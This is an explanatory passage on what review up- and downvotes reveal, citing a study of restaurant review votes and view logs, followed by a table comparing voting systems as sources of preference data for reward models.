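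How much information a site loses depends on what its downvotes meant. In *Review Helpfulness Scores vs. Review Unhelpfulness Scores*, Yu, Gutt and Khern-am-nuai (2024) analyzed 157,285 reviews from a restaurant platform where readers could vote "helpful" or "not helpful". Longer reviews and reviews with more photos got more helpful votes but not significantly fewer unhelpful ones. Users who had received a larger share of unhelpful votes one month cast more of them the next, which looks more like retaliation than a judgment of quality. But the platform had only about one unhelpful vote for every 50 reviews, so a moderate relationship between unhelpful votes and review quality would have been hard to detect.

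That platform also logged views. When views doubled, helpful votes rose by only about 30% and unhelpful votes by about 68%, after adjusting for the review and its author. Dividing the net score by views would therefore penalize widely read reviews. The log may also have been incomplete. The average review had 6.3 recorded views and 6.0 helpful votes, so either nearly every reader voted or people could vote from a list without opening the review. To correct for exposure, a site has to record which reviews appeared on the screen, not just which ones people opened.

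Removing downvotes also changes what people write, so a developer can't treat reviews from before and after the change as the same kind of data.

### Comparing the systems

| System | Exposure | Vote rate | Direction | Intensity | Single order for a reward model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind pairwise votes | Equal within each pair | People who don't vote are missing | Choice between two answers | Not recorded | Yes, although majority choices may cycle |
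| Random order, hidden scores | Equal on average | Still affects the score | Up or down | Only through who votes | Yes |
| Separate karma and agreement votes | Not corrected | Affects both scores | Separates approval from agreement | Only through strong votes | No, until someone chooses a weight |
| Community Notes | Mostly corrected, if both sides rate the note | People who don't rate are missing | Separates shared support from viewpoint | Three grades only | Yes, by note effect |
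| Karma-weighted strong votes | Not corrected | Still affects the score | Up or down | Mixed with the voter's status | Yes |
| Quadratic voting | Not corrected | People who care little buy few votes | For or against | Proportional, if p and the value of credits are equal | Yes |
| Upvotes only | Not corrected | Still affects the score | Dislike looks like not voting | Only through who votes | Yes |
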